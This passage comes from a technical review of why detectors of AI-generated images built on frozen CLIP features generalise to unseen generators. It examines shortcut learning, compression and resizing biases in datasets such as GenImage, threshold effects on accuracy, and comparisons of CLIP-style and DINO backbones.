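An ordinary classifier that has learnt the training data correctly therefore follows the shortcut. Ignoring the shortcut would raise its test accuracy by thirty points but lower its training accuracy by ten, and nothing in the training data favours doing so.

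The trace still affects the size of the score. On the test images the AUC is 0.65, although accuracy is at chance. If all the test images have content that was associated with "real" in training, every score is negative, so the detector labels every image real, but the AUC is 0.80, the same as for the trace alone. The church detector's scores on bedrooms followed much the same pattern.

### Why readable content can make the shortcut easier

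The example so far treats the two features as equally easy to read. In a real feature space, some properties of an image produce large differences between vectors and others produce small ones. Suppose the encoder outputs $ac$ and $bt$, where $a$ and $b$ set how widely each feature spreads the images. If a linear probe starts with zero weights, the first step of gradient descent on the usual logistic loss gives the two features contributions to the score in the ratio

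$$0.8\,a^2 : 0.6\,b^2$$

The factors 0.8 and 0.6 are the correlations of content and trace with the label in training. Each feature's spread counts twice, first in the gradient and again when the probe multiplies the feature by its new weight. With equal spreads, content starts with a 4 to 3 advantage over the trace. If content's spread is three times the trace's, the advantage is 12 to 1.

CLIP's pretraining probably favours content, because captions mostly describe what an image shows. An orderly semantic space may therefore make the shortcut of relying on content easier to learn, which is the opposite of what would support the claim.

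It is less clear how long the head start lasts. If a linear probe trains to convergence without any penalty on its weights, the contributions end up at 2.20 and 1.39 whatever the spreads. Nonlinear networks behave differently. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's artificial datasets, one feature predicted the label 90% of the time and a more available one predicted it less often. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer over-relied on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so more. In one setting that produced this bias, the more available feature predicted 85% of labels and was 64 times as strong in the input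 as the other feature.

Linear models may also favour shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse networks through the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. Under squared loss, the unlearnt part of the label along the kernel's $i$-th direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda_i$ is the direction's eigenvalue and $t$ here is the training time. When most training images share the shortcut, it lies along directions with large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues show that even a linear network learns these directions faster, and that they influence its output more after training.

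The two papers differ partly because Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes that images within a group vary little, while Lim and colleagues allow them to vary a lot. Hermann and colleagues also define the shortcut as the less predictive of two features, while Lim and colleagues define it as the one that dominates the training set, as content does in the example above. Neither paper studies CLIP features, but both give reason to expect a fine-tuned detector to pick up readable content early.

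### The extra assumption

For the claim to hold, something must stop content from serving as evidence but leave it available as a frame. Chu and colleagues use shuffling to stop content from serving as evidence. In the two-feature example, shuffling would ideally lower content's predictivity in training from 90% to 50%.

With that change alone, the best classifier follows the trace and scores 80% in both domains, regardless of how the encoder arranges content. The semantic space contributes only if it raises accuracy above 80%, for instance by correcting the trace for content, as in the example of walls and skies.

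The claim therefore assumes that knowing what an image shows makes it easier to tell whether the image is real or generated, even when the content is unfamiliar. In CLIP's semantic space, the direction from real images to generated ones should be roughly the same for every kind of content. It should also differ from the directions that separate kinds of content, or the detector can't distinguish a change of origin from a change of scene. Well-separated content clusters do not guarantee either property.

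GenImage's real and generated images share the same categories, so the category of the main object should help little in telling them apart. A shortcut in that dataset is more likely to involve composition, lighting or style. Chu and colleagues plot clusters of cats, dogs and buses, so their plots concern object category, which was already a weak shortcut.

### Regularisation in the ordinary sense

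Chu and colleagues call CLIP's deep layers an "inherent regularizer". In machine learning, a regulariser is normally a penalty on what a model learns or a limit to what it can learn. A common penalty adds $\lambda(w_c^2 + w_t^2)$ to the training loss, where $w_c$ and $w_t$ are the weights on the two features and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The contributions to the score are $u_c = a w_c$ and $u_t = b w_t$, so the penalty equals

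$$\lambda\left(\frac{u_c^2}{a^2} + \frac{u_t^2}{b^2}\right)$$

A widely spread feature incurs little penalty because it needs only a small weight to have a large effect. Under a heavy penalty, the contributions of content and the trace settle near the same ratio as after the first training step, $0.8a^2 : 0.6b^2$, where $a$ is how widely content spreads the images and $b$ is how widely the trace does. If content spreads them three times as widely as the trace, the penalty strengthens the shortcut. If the trace spreads them three times as widely as content, the trace outweighs content by 6.75 to 1 and the classifier reaches 80% on the test set. The penalty helps only when $b$ exceeds $a$ by more than about 15%, so it does not help in a space that separates images chiefly by content.

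Freezing layers rules out every detector that would need different weights in those layers, which may well reduce overfitting. It does not specifically rule out detectors that use content, because the final classifier can still separate two content clusters. If freezing helps only by leaving fewer weights to train, it would help equally in an encoder with no orderly semantics. CLIP's feature space counts as a semantic regulariser only if it makes boundaries based on content harder to learn than boundaries based on origin.

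### The rivals

The most direct rival explanation is that many generators leave a common signal in their images and pretrained encoders happen to preserve it, so a classifier that learns the signal from one generator also works on others. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) propose such a signal for diffusion models. They place it in low to middle spatial frequencies, which capture gradual variations across the image more than its finest texture, and consider it unrelated to content.

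*SSAFE* (2026) likewise attributes the success of frozen multimodal encoders to cues about the generator that exist alongside semantic structure, but describes these cues as generator-specific. Such cues transfer only if the training set includes a similar generator, and *SSAFE* selects eight representative generators for training. If generators shared a common signal, the choice of training generators should matter less. The common-signal explanation must also account for why networks trained end to end miss that signal. They may find stronger traces that are peculiar to the training generator and that CLIP's features partly discard.

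In object recognition, the main rival explanation is the breadth of CLIP's pretraining data. If CLIP saw many sketches and paintings in pretraining, a test on sketches does not show generalisation to a new domain. According to Kempf and colleagues, recent research is converging on the diversity of CLIP's training data as the main cause of its robustness. In the detection of generated images, breadth could help because the encoder has seen photographs from many cameras and at many levels of compression, so an unusual photograph is less likely to look generated. Breadth and semantics could both be part of the explanation, since varied data may teach CLIP to represent content in the same way across domains. An experiment to separate them would have to change how CLIP organises content without changing its training images.

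A third possibility is that any strong frozen backbone limits overfitting. A linear probe on ViT-L/14 trains only 769 numbers, far fewer than LoRA. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA mostly lowered accuracy on unfamiliar images compared with a linear probe, although Cozzolino and colleagues found that it slightly raised AUC for DINOv3. The benefit of freezing could come from training few weights or from leaving the features unaltered. *Reading, Not Adapting* (2026) partly separates these explanations, because its detector keeps DINOv3 frozen but trains a more elaborate component to read features from several depths.

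Freezing alone cannot explain CLIP's generalisation, since a frozen network with random weights would have just as few weights to train. CLIP's features must already contain something useful. The freezing explanation also doesn't apply directly to Chu and colleagues' detector, because they tuned most of CLIP's blocks with LoRA.

Scale might matter more than what an encoder learns about content. A larger encoder trained on more images may retain more distinctions of every kind, including those between real and generated images. Cozzolino and colleagues found that detection improved with size within the DINOv3 family. Comparisons between families are harder to interpret because newer encoders tend to be larger and trained on more, and more recent, images.

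Another rival explanation is that encoders saw generated images during pretraining. Zhou and colleagues counted web addresses from two image-generation platforms in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found a rapid increase from 2023. They suggest that encoders trained on captions learn to associate generated images with phrases like "AI generated", while encoders trained without captions learn to separate them from other images by their statistics. They describe their evidence as indirect and do not claim to have established the cause.

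If captions teach an encoder the concept of a generated image, the encoder treats an image's origin as part of its content. Detection then resembles object recognition, and the detector identifies generated images by their semantics. This differs from Chu and colleagues' explanation, in which semantics only keeps the detector from going wrong. It also can't account for the original observation, because the frozen-CLIP detector already worked on diffusion models even though CLIP predates the spread of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney images on the web.

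A rival explanation is that some of the apparent generalisation comes from bias in the test sets. A detector that had learnt a consistent difference in compression or size between real and generated images would appear to work on every generator in a benchmark, but would fail once both classes had the same compression and size.

Shuai and colleagues argue that when the traces of forgery are weak or unfamiliar, a fine-tuned detector falls back on the semantic structure it inherited from pretraining. This account, which they call semantic fallback, concerns failures more than successes. On their view, CLIP detectors generalise in spite of this structure, so weakening it should help them generalise.

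### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts for five detection tests. The unbiased-data test gives real and generated images the same format, compression and size. The backbone test replaces CLIP with a strong encoder trained without captions. The fixed-content test remakes a photograph with a generator, preserving its content, and records whether the detector's score rises. The fourth test deletes the semantic directions from the features before training the classifier, and the fifth retrains an encoder on different data or with different supervision. All but the fixed-content test measure accuracy on unfamiliar generators.

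Within a column, the same letter marks the same prediction. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Unbiased data | Changed backbone | Fixed content | Removed semantic directions | Changed pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regulariser | A: stays high | A: falls | A: score rises | A: falls | A: falls if content becomes less organised |
| Common signal of origin | A: stays high | B: no fall | A: score rises | B: little change | B: little change if the signal survives |
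| Broad pretraining data | A: stays high | B: no fall if the data are as broad | – | – | C: falls without images like those in the test |
| Frozen backbone | A: stays high | B: no fall | – | B: little change | B: little change if the encoder stays strong |
| Scale | A: stays high | B: no fall if the encoder is as large | – | – | D: falls with fewer images or a smaller encoder |
| Exposure to generated images | A: stays high | B: no fall if exposure is as great | A: score rises | A or B, depending on whether the directions include origin | C: falls without generated images |
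| Bias in the test sets | B: falls | B: no fall | B: little change if the format stays the same | B: little change | B: little change |
| Semantic fallback | – | – | B: little change if the trace is weak | C: rises | E: rises if content becomes less dominant |

Testing on unbiased data separates test-set bias from nearly every other explanation, but does little to separate those other explanations from each other. It still has to come first, because a detector that relies on compression could give misleading results in every other test.

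Replacing the CLIP backbone with an encoder trained without captions tests the version of the claim in which language supervision makes CLIP special. If the replacement generalises as well as CLIP, that is evidence against this version, but it won't show which rival is right, since most of them predict the same result. A defender could reply that the other encoder also organises content well. This reply concedes that the benefit isn't unique to CLIP, and it predicts that encoders that represent content more consistently should generalise better, even after allowing for size and training data.

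The semantic-regulariser claim and the common-signal explanation both predict that the detector's score will rise when a generator remakes a photograph with the same content, because under both, the detector responds to traces of generation. This test can show that content is not the detector's main evidence, but not whether content helps the detector interpret those traces.

Removing semantic directions from the features distinguishes these two explanations from each other and from semantic fallback. A fall in accuracy would need careful interpretation because, as Shuai and colleagues point out, some components of a feature vector may carry both content and evidence of forgery, so deleting them could remove both. A suitable control would delete the same number of other directions that account for as much of the variation in the features. If accuracy barely changes, the method may have missed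 some semantic information, which one can check by trying to recognise the content from the remaining features. The test has no counterpart in object recognition, where deleting the semantic directions would remove the information needed to identify the object.

In detection, changing the pretraining data can hardly separate two explanations, broad coverage and exposure to generated images. Both predict worse performance if generated images are removed, because that removes the domain the detector will later be used on. They differ only about photographs, since broad coverage predicts that a narrower range of photographs would also reduce performance.

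Several explanations could be true at once. A common signal in the features and a classifier with few trained weights might together explain the frozen-CLIP result, even if the arrangement of content contributes nothing. If the semantic-regulariser claim is true, generalisation must vary with that arrangement even when the signal of origin, the number of trained weights and the pretraining images stay the same.

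## Ruling out dataset and metric effects

Biased test data or a shift in the scores relative to the threshold can raise cross-domain accuracy without any mechanism inside the backbone. Either can be mistaken for an effect of CLIP's semantic space, so a study of the mechanism has to rule both out first.

### Compression

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Patrick Grommelt and colleagues found that GenImage's photographs are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, while its generated images are uncompressed PNGs. Five other datasets they examined had a similar mismatch, including the diffusion test sets of the 2023 frozen-CLIP study.

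Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on the original GenImage and found that they tended to label generated images as real after JPEG compression. Compression might have caused this by destroying the traces of generation, so they also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. The detector trained on Midjourney images recognised 80.5% of the photographs as real before compression, 94.8% after light compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60, which shows that it was treating compression itself as a sign that an image was real.

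The problem persists in newer work. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a face dataset in which the photographs all share one JPEG quantisation table and the generated images share another, so the file header alone separates the classes. One of the detectors tested on this dataset reached an AUC of 0.996. The same detectors did badly on screenshots, which all go through the same rescaling and compression. They may have failed because they don't transfer to new domains, or only because they had lost a compression cue.

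CLIP's features do not prevent this shortcut. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) trained a CLIP-based detector on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. They measured the score shift $C(T(x)) - C(x)$, where $C(x)$ is the detector's score for image $x$, between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a transformation such as compression. The table gives the mean shift over a range of JPEG qualities.

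| Compression in training | Shift on real images | Shift on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random, both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Photographs only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated images only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

When only the photographs in the training set were compressed, compressing any kind of image made the classifier more likely to label it "real". When only the generated images were compressed, compression made it more likely to label an image "generated". Compression perfectly predicted the label in this experiment, which is an extreme case, but the original GenImage comes close to it. CLIP's semantic space did not stop the classifier from learning a shortcut based on file format, though it may still prevent shortcuts based on content.

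### Size and resizing

GenImage's generators produce squares of four fixed sizes, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide, while most of its photographs measure around 450 pixels a side. Resizing to a 224-pixel network input shrinks such a photograph by about half, shrinks a 256-pixel GLIDE image by only an eighth, and enlarges a 128-pixel BigGAN image. Shrinking removes fine detail and enlarging adds interpolation patterns, so a detector can use the strength of these effects to distinguish real images from generated ones. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors tended to do worst on photographs close in size to the generated images used in training. Cropping does not fully solve the problem, because a BigGAN image must still be padded or enlarged to fill a 224-pixel crop.

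The choice of preprocessing can change the results a great deal, even when it is the same for both classes. Zheng and colleagues ran their patch-based detector once with resizing and once with zero padding. Padding raised accuracy from 10.3% to 61.9% on SITD, whose images measure over 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, but lowered it from 91.5% to 60.7% on GauGAN. Average accuracy over 31 test sets rose from 82.1% to 86.0%. A comparison between two backbones means little if their preprocessing differs in this way.

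### Content

The church and bedroom experiment showed that a change of scene can make a ResNet-50 detector fail even when the generator stays the same. Zheng and colleagues also tested a frozen-CLIP detector for this weakness, training it on Stable Diffusion images and photographs from the web, then testing it on six versions of Latent Diffusion, each with different content, such as bedrooms, churches or faces. It reached 66.4% accuracy and 79.4% average precision, while NPR, a detector that uses only relations between neighbouring pixels, reached 90.4% and 94.8%. If CLIP's organised semantics protected a detector against changes of content, we would expect the CLIP detector to score higher.

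However, this test is imperfect because changing the content usually changes the processing too. For instance, one of Zheng and colleagues' collections of face photographs consists of resized crops from video. GenImage matches object categories, but Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a much larger web collection than ImageNet, so a detector could still learn the difference in style between LAION and ImageNet.

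### Equalising the data

Grommelt and colleagues built an unbiased version of GenImage by restricting the training data. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of roughly 450 to 550 pixels, compressed the generated images to the same quality, and took equal numbers of photographs and generated images from each category. They could do this only for the three generators with 512-pixel output. These restrictions cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy over all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T. Transfer from Stable Diffusion to Wukong fell by about seven points, so part of the near-perfect transfer between them came from their shared image size.

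These gains exceed the 8.4 points that Chu and colleagues obtained by shuffling patches, and neither network contains CLIP. Removing a shortcut from the training data can evidently improve generalisation without relying on an organised semantic space. Shuffling might also remove some of the same bias, because 14-pixel patches do not align with JPEG's 8-pixel blocks, so shuffling them disrupts the block grid. Repeating the shuffling experiment on equalised data would show how much of the benefit remains.

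Compression is hard to equalise between real and generated images. Random JPEG augmentation, a common precaution, compresses the photographs a second time but the generated images only once, which leaves a difference the detector can find. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a related problem. In its dataset, an earlier conversion had removed the original JPEG grid from the real images but not from the synthetic ones, so compressing both classes again would have left an aligned double grid only in the synthetic images.

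Applying the correction to the test set sharply lowers some published scores. AIDE's published accuracy on GenImage is 86.9%, but it scored 60.2% when Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) tested it on a small version with compressed generated images in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. Li and colleagues report a similar 61.2% after compressing the generated images to quality 96. A shift in AIDE's scores may explain the drop, since Ricker and colleagues found that compression moved them strongly towards "real". The correction is becoming routine, and *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) applies it as an established protocol.

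### Regenerated pairs and new photographs

Guillaro and colleagues went further by making each generated training image from a photograph. They passed 51,517 photographs through Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model, which normally fills in a masked area. With an empty mask, the model regenerates the picture with the same content, so the detector has little to learn from except the traces of generation.

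They then trained a DINOv2 vision transformer end to end on these pairs. Its mean balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on real and generated images, was 81.4% over ten test sets. The same network scored 61.9% when the generated training images came from text descriptions of the photographs. Adding versions with replaced objects and stronger augmentation raised the figure to 96.4%.

Better data helped CLIP too. A CLIP-based detector reached 73.9% when trained on the new dataset, compared with 45.2% when trained on ProGAN images. The 45.2% is suspiciously low, because the frozen-CLIP detector released in 2023, also trained on ProGAN images, scored 62.4% on the same tests. The gain over that detector is still 11.5 points, which is large compared with most of the effects that a study of CLIP's semantic space would try to explain.

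With aligned data, freezing the backbone no longer helped. A linear probe on DINOv2 scored 68.5%, while end-to-end training scored 95.2%. In the 2023 study, CLIP fine-tuned on ProGAN images did about 20 points worse than frozen CLIP. The encoders and test sets differ, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that fine-tuning does the most damage when the training data contain a shortcut. If so, freezing CLIP helps partly because it protects against bad data.

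The source of the real test images also matters. Guillaro and colleagues compared images that DALL-E 3 made from two photo collections. Scores from RINE, a detector that uses CLIP's intermediate layers, could fall on opposite sides of the threshold depending on the collection. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) found that the best threshold for several detectors varied with the source of the real photographs. Testing on photographs from a collection not used in training exposes this dependence.

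CLIP still generalises to some extent under these controls. Cozzolino and colleagues trained a linear probe on the unbiased GenImage and took their real test photographs from RAISE, a separate collection of raw camera images. With OpenCLIP as the backbone, the probe had an AUC of 89.6% on the generator it was trained on and averaged 84.3% on nine others. Dataset bias therefore does not fully explain the original observation, although it may well account for part of the reported accuracy.

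### Biased artifacts

Aligned pairs can introduce their own, narrower bias. If one autoencoder makes all the generated training images, the detector may learn traces specific to that autoencoder, which Li and colleagues call artifact bias. With a DINOv2 backbone, DDA, an earlier detector trained on autoencoder reconstructions, averages 90.0% on diffusion models but 72.5% on GANs.

To broaden the training data, Li and colleagues made a second set of generated images by shrinking photographs to a quarter of their width and restoring them with SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges pictures. The detector trained on autoencoder images was better at detecting diffusion model output, while the one trained on SRGAN images was better on GANs. Over both families, the autoencoder-trained detector averaged 91.0%, the SRGAN-trained detector 88.3%, and a combination of the two 94.6%. All used the same backbone, so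 the differences come from how closely the training artifacts resemble those in the test set. High accuracy on an "unseen" generator may therefore mean only that it leaves traces similar to those in training.

### Ten scores

Equalising the data does not remove the threshold problem. Suppose a detector scores five photographs and five generated images from a new domain, and labels an image as generated if its score is above 0.5.

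| | Photographs | Generated images | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41 | 50% | 1 |
| After adding 0.32 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.40, 0.43, 0.46 | 0.53, 0.58, 0.63, 0.68, 0.73 | 100% | 1 |

Every generated image scores higher than every photograph, so the ranking is already perfect. But all ten scores lie below 0.5, so the detector labels every image real. Adding 0.32 to each score raises accuracy from 50% to 100% without adding any information about how the classes differ. Adding 0.5 would bring accuracy back to 50%, because the detector would then label every image generated. In a linear probe, changing the constant $b$ can have the same effect without changing the features or their weights.

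Zheng and colleagues repeated the church and bedroom tests with shuffled patches and reported accuracy at six thresholds. The last column below shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It is the best of the six accuracies minus the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

| Training and test scenes | Shuffling | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best accuracy | Lost to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches, then bedrooms | No | 50.0% | 95.3% | 45.3 points |
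| Churches, then bedrooms | Yes | 94.2% | 99.3% | 5.1 points |
| Bedrooms, then churches | No | 50.0% | 85.4% | 35.4 points |
| Bedrooms, then churches | Yes | 51.2% | 97.0% | 45.8 points |

At a threshold of 0.5, shuffling raises accuracy by 44 points on bedrooms and hardly at all on churches. About 40 of those 44 points come from where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Accuracy at the best threshold rose by only 4 points on bedrooms, compared with nearly 12 on churches. The effect of regenerated pairs on DINOv2 also depended mostly on the threshold, since balanced accuracy rose by 19.5 points while AUC rose only from 93.5% to 94.7%.

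Studies should therefore report AUC, accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance, and, only as a diagnostic, accuracy at the best threshold. Computing AUC separately for each generator allows each one a different threshold. A single AUC over the images from all generators and photo sources shows whether their scores are comparable.

AUC can also mislead when the data are biased. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy compression seemed to improve one detector's AUC on GenImage by 0.022, but half of that gain disappeared once all images had the same initial compression. Measuring how scores shift helps expose such cases, particularly on real images, which have no traces of generation for compression to destroy.

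### A checklist for studies of the mechanism

1. Match the format, compression history and size of real and generated images, in training and in testing.
2. Match their content, and include test scenes absent from training.
3. Take some real test photographs from a source not used in training.
4. Test on both GANs and diffusion models, and leave the training generator out of the average.
5. Use the same training data and preprocessing for every backbone or method under comparison.
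6. Report AUC alongside accuracy at fixed and best thresholds, over several training runs.
7. Recompress and resize the real test images, and check that their scores barely move.

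## Comparing backbones trained with and without language

If language supervision gives CLIP the semantic structure that makes its detectors generalise, detectors built on encoders trained only on images should generalise worse. Researchers can test this by freezing an encoder of each kind, fitting the same classifier to both and comparing the results on images from unfamiliar generators. The comparison is informative only if the encoders match in size, pretraining data and input resolution, because each of these can improve detection by itself.

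Most of the vision-only encoders in these comparisons belong to Meta's DINO family, which learns by self-distillation. A student network and a teacher network receive differently cropped and distorted versions of the same image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The method uses no captions or category labels, whereas CLIP-style encoders learn by matching images to captions.

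### ImageNet encoders in 2023

Ojha and colleagues compared four backbones in the 2023 paper that introduced the frozen-CLIP detector. They trained a linear layer on ProGAN images using features from CLIP's ViT-L/14, CLIP's version of ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. The CLIP encoders generalised better than the ImageNet ones, and ViT-L/14 did better than CLIP's ResNet-50.

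The two ResNet-50s are the closest match because their architectures are nearly the same. But CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images, and Ojha and colleagues suggested that it might do better because those included a wider variety of real images. The ImageNet encoders were also trained on category labels, which are a form of semantic supervision. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP's pretraining was better for detection than ImageNet pretraining, but it doesn't show that language was the reason.

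### Eight frozen encoders on ten generators

Cozzolino and colleagues obtained their OpenCLIP result on equalised data as part of a comparison of eight frozen encoders. For each encoder, they trained a linear layer on 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and as many ImageNet photographs, all resized to 224 pixels. MetaCLIP 1 and 2 are Meta's reconstructions of CLIP, trained on new collections of captioned images. The table gives AUC in per cent for six of the encoders. The other two, convolutional versions of DINOv3, averaged 88.2% and 91.5% over the ten generators.

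| Encoder | Captions in pretraining | All ten generators | Nine unseen generators | Stable Diffusion 3 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Yes | 84.9 | 84.3 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| MetaCLIP 1 | Yes | 92.6 | 92.1 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | Yes | 96.9 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | No | 89.6 | 90.0 | 79.6 | 73.2 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | No | 94.1 | 93.7 | 81.1 | 76.9 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | No | 98.8 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 92.2 |

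The best encoder in the table learned without captions, so a detector does not need language supervision to generalise well. The three CLIP-style encoders all learned from captions, but they still differ by up to 12 points. Cozzolino and colleagues attribute the overall trend to model size and capacity. The DINOv3 results support this explanation. However, the table gives no sizes for the CLIP-style encoders, so MetaCLIP 2 might lead OpenCLIP because it is larger or because it learned from better data.

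Results differ widely between generators, which the averages don't show. On Firefly, Adobe's image generator, DINOv3 ViT-L scores 12.6 points below OpenCLIP, even though OpenCLIP has the lowest average of all. It also does worse than OpenCLIP on Stable Diffusion 3. These two generators account for all of MetaCLIP 2's lead over DINOv3 ViT-L. On the other seven unseen generators, DINOv3 ViT-L averages 97.9% and MetaCLIP 2 97.6%.

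If language supervision generally made features more stable across domains, MetaCLIP 2 should clearly outperform DINOv3 ViT-L on most of the nine unseen generators. It leads on six, but by less than two points on four of those. The large gaps on Stable Diffusion 3 and Firefly suggest that the encoders preserve different traces of generation, and that DINOv3 ViT-L partly loses those left by these two generators. The largest DINOv3 model nearly closes the gap on Firefly and outperforms MetaCLIP 2 on Stable Diffusion 3, so an encoder can evidently learn to preserve these traces without captions.

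### DINOv3 and CLIP without training

Huang and colleagues reported a larger advantage for DINOv3 on So-Fake-OOD, a test set that includes images from ten commercial generators. Their simplest detector, which learns no weights, separately averages the features of 1,000 photographs and of 1,000 images from a latent diffusion model, then assigns each test image to the closer average by cosine similarity. With this detector, frozen DINOv3 reached 73.4% accuracy and frozen CLIP reached 55.9%.

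They suggest that language supervision causes CLIP's lower score, because matching captions may teach an encoder to overlook visual details that the captions omit. This is close to the opposite of the semantic-regulariser claim. But the DINOv3 encoder in this comparison is also much larger, with about seven billion weights compared with about 300 million in CLIP's ViT-L. When they fitted a linear layer to selected features from DINOv3 encoders of different sizes, accuracy rose from 64.6% for the smallest to 76.7% for ViT-L and 87.5% for the seven-billion-weight model.

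With the same procedure, DINOv2 ViT-L scored 61.2%, more than 15 points below DINOv3 ViT-L. Both encoders learned without captions and have about the same number of weights, so neither language nor size explains the difference. Training data and method can therefore change the score by about as much as the 17.5 points that Huang and colleagues attribute to language.

### Frozen and adapted CLIP

The 2023 detector keeps CLIP frozen and trains only a linear layer. It scored 49.6% on the same images, 6.3 points below frozen CLIP with the averaging rule. Huang and colleagues describe this as a comparison between an adapted backbone and a frozen one, and conclude that large-scale adaptation may damage a backbone's ability to generalise. But their table of computing requirements lists only about 1,500 trainable weights for the 2023 detector, far too few for a fine-tuned ViT-L.

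The gap therefore cannot show what happens when training alters CLIP's features. It could come from the classifier, since a learned linear layer and a comparison with two averages draw different boundaries. It could also come from the training images. The 2023 detector was trained on ProGAN images, while the averages were computed with images from a latent diffusion model, which has more in common with most of the commercial generators in the test. A badly placed threshold could also contribute, since the comparison reports only accuracy.

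Another of their results suggests that the training images matter. A CLIP detector adapted on latent diffusion images scored 68.8%, about 13 points above frozen CLIP with the averaging rule and 19 points above the version adapted on ProGAN images, so adaptation evidently did not hurt in this case. This result narrows the gap between CLIP and DINOv3. A linear layer on all of DINOv3's final features, trained on 2,000 images, scored 73.6%, less than five points above the adapted CLIP detector, even though DINOv3's encoder is much larger.

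Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L on 360,000 photographs and as many latent diffusion images. Over ten epochs, its accuracy stayed between 74.5% and 75.1%, compared with 75.0% for the frozen version. The extra training did not noticeably improve or harm generalisation.

### Filtering, masking and shuffling

Huang and colleagues altered the test images and measured the change in accuracy to find out what DINOv3 responds to. A low-pass filter keeps gradual variations and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. With the cutoff at half the frequency range, accuracy was 16.2 points higher on low-pass images than on high-pass ones. They conclude that DINOv3 relies mainly on low frequencies. Cozzolino and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 by comparing photographs with regenerated copies.

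High-pass filtering makes an image look unlike anything in the encoder's pretraining data, so accuracy can fall even if the useful evidence is still there. For example, filtering lowered accuracy with DINOv3's summary vector, the CLS token, by 31.3 points. A linear layer fitted to this vector was about 70% accurate on unaltered images, and a 31.3-point drop from a similar starting point would leave accuracy below 50%. The filter probably pushed most images to the same side of the linear layer's decision boundary.

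Compression results also count against a purely low-frequency explanation. Huang and colleagues' best detector fell from 87.5% to 69.8% accuracy after JPEG compression at quality 70, which mostly removes fine detail. Halving the image size lowered its accuracy by only 3.4 points. A DINOv3 detector of the same size that Cozzolino and colleagues trained on about 324,000 images stayed fairly stable even at quality 55. The type of evidence a detector uses may therefore depend on its training as well as its backbone.

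Huang and colleagues also tested the detector on images with altered patches. Replacing half of the patches with their mean colour lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on average, so the evidence the detector uses must be spread widely over the image. Shuffling patches within local neighbourhoods lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on average and by 11.1 points on images from HiDream. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector depends critically on global spatial organisation.

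The size of the drop supports a weaker conclusion. If accuracy starts at 73.4%, a loss of 5.6 points removes about a quarter of the margin over chance, so most of the evidence survives this kind of shuffling. Accuracy did fall almost to chance when they shuffled all the patches, but they had first removed the fine detail with a low-pass filter. Without a result for shuffling all the patches without the filter, it is hard to tell whether the detector needs the layout or can use either layout or detail.

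The effect also differed between parts of the encoder's output. DINOv3 produces one vector per image patch, a CLS token and four register tokens, which store information about the whole image. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 6.2 points with the patch vectors but raised it by 2.4 with the CLS token and by 4.7 with the register tokens. Shuffling can therefore raise the accuracy of one detector and lower that of another with the same frozen encoder, depending on which vectors each uses.

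These results are consistent with Chu and colleagues' finding that training CLIP on shuffled images helps, because here the images were shuffled only at test time. Huang and colleagues ran these tests only on DINOv3, so we can't tell from them whether CLIP relies on different evidence. Low frequencies and spatial layout carry much of an image's content, so a detector that needs them could be using either content or broad traces of generation.

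### Where CLIP-style encoders do better

Abdullah, Ebert and Wasenmüller (2026), in *TAP into the Patch Tokens*, found that recent CLIP-style encoders generally outperformed the DINO family. They trained a linear layer on the CLS token or equivalent output of each frozen encoder, using photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from the OpenSDI dataset. They tested each layer on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four other generators. Some images are wholly generated, and others are photographs with one inpainted region.

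Their results cover several encoder sizes and resolutions, so we can compare closely matched pairs. The two encoders in each pair below use the same number of image patches, and in the first three pairs they are also the same size. SigLIP 2 and PE-Core are CLIP-style encoders from Google and Meta. The figures are mean accuracy over the five generators.

| Encoder size | Patches per image | CLIP-style encoder | Vision-only encoder |
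|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 256 | CLIP: 67.1% | DINOv2: 67.1% |
| ViT-L | 256 | SigLIP 2: 78.5% | DINOv3: 79.5% |
| ViT-L | 1,024 | SigLIP 2: 86.5% | DINOv3: 79.5% |
| Largest of each kind | 1,024 | PE-Core ViT-G: 89.8% | DINOv3 ViT-7B: 82.8% |

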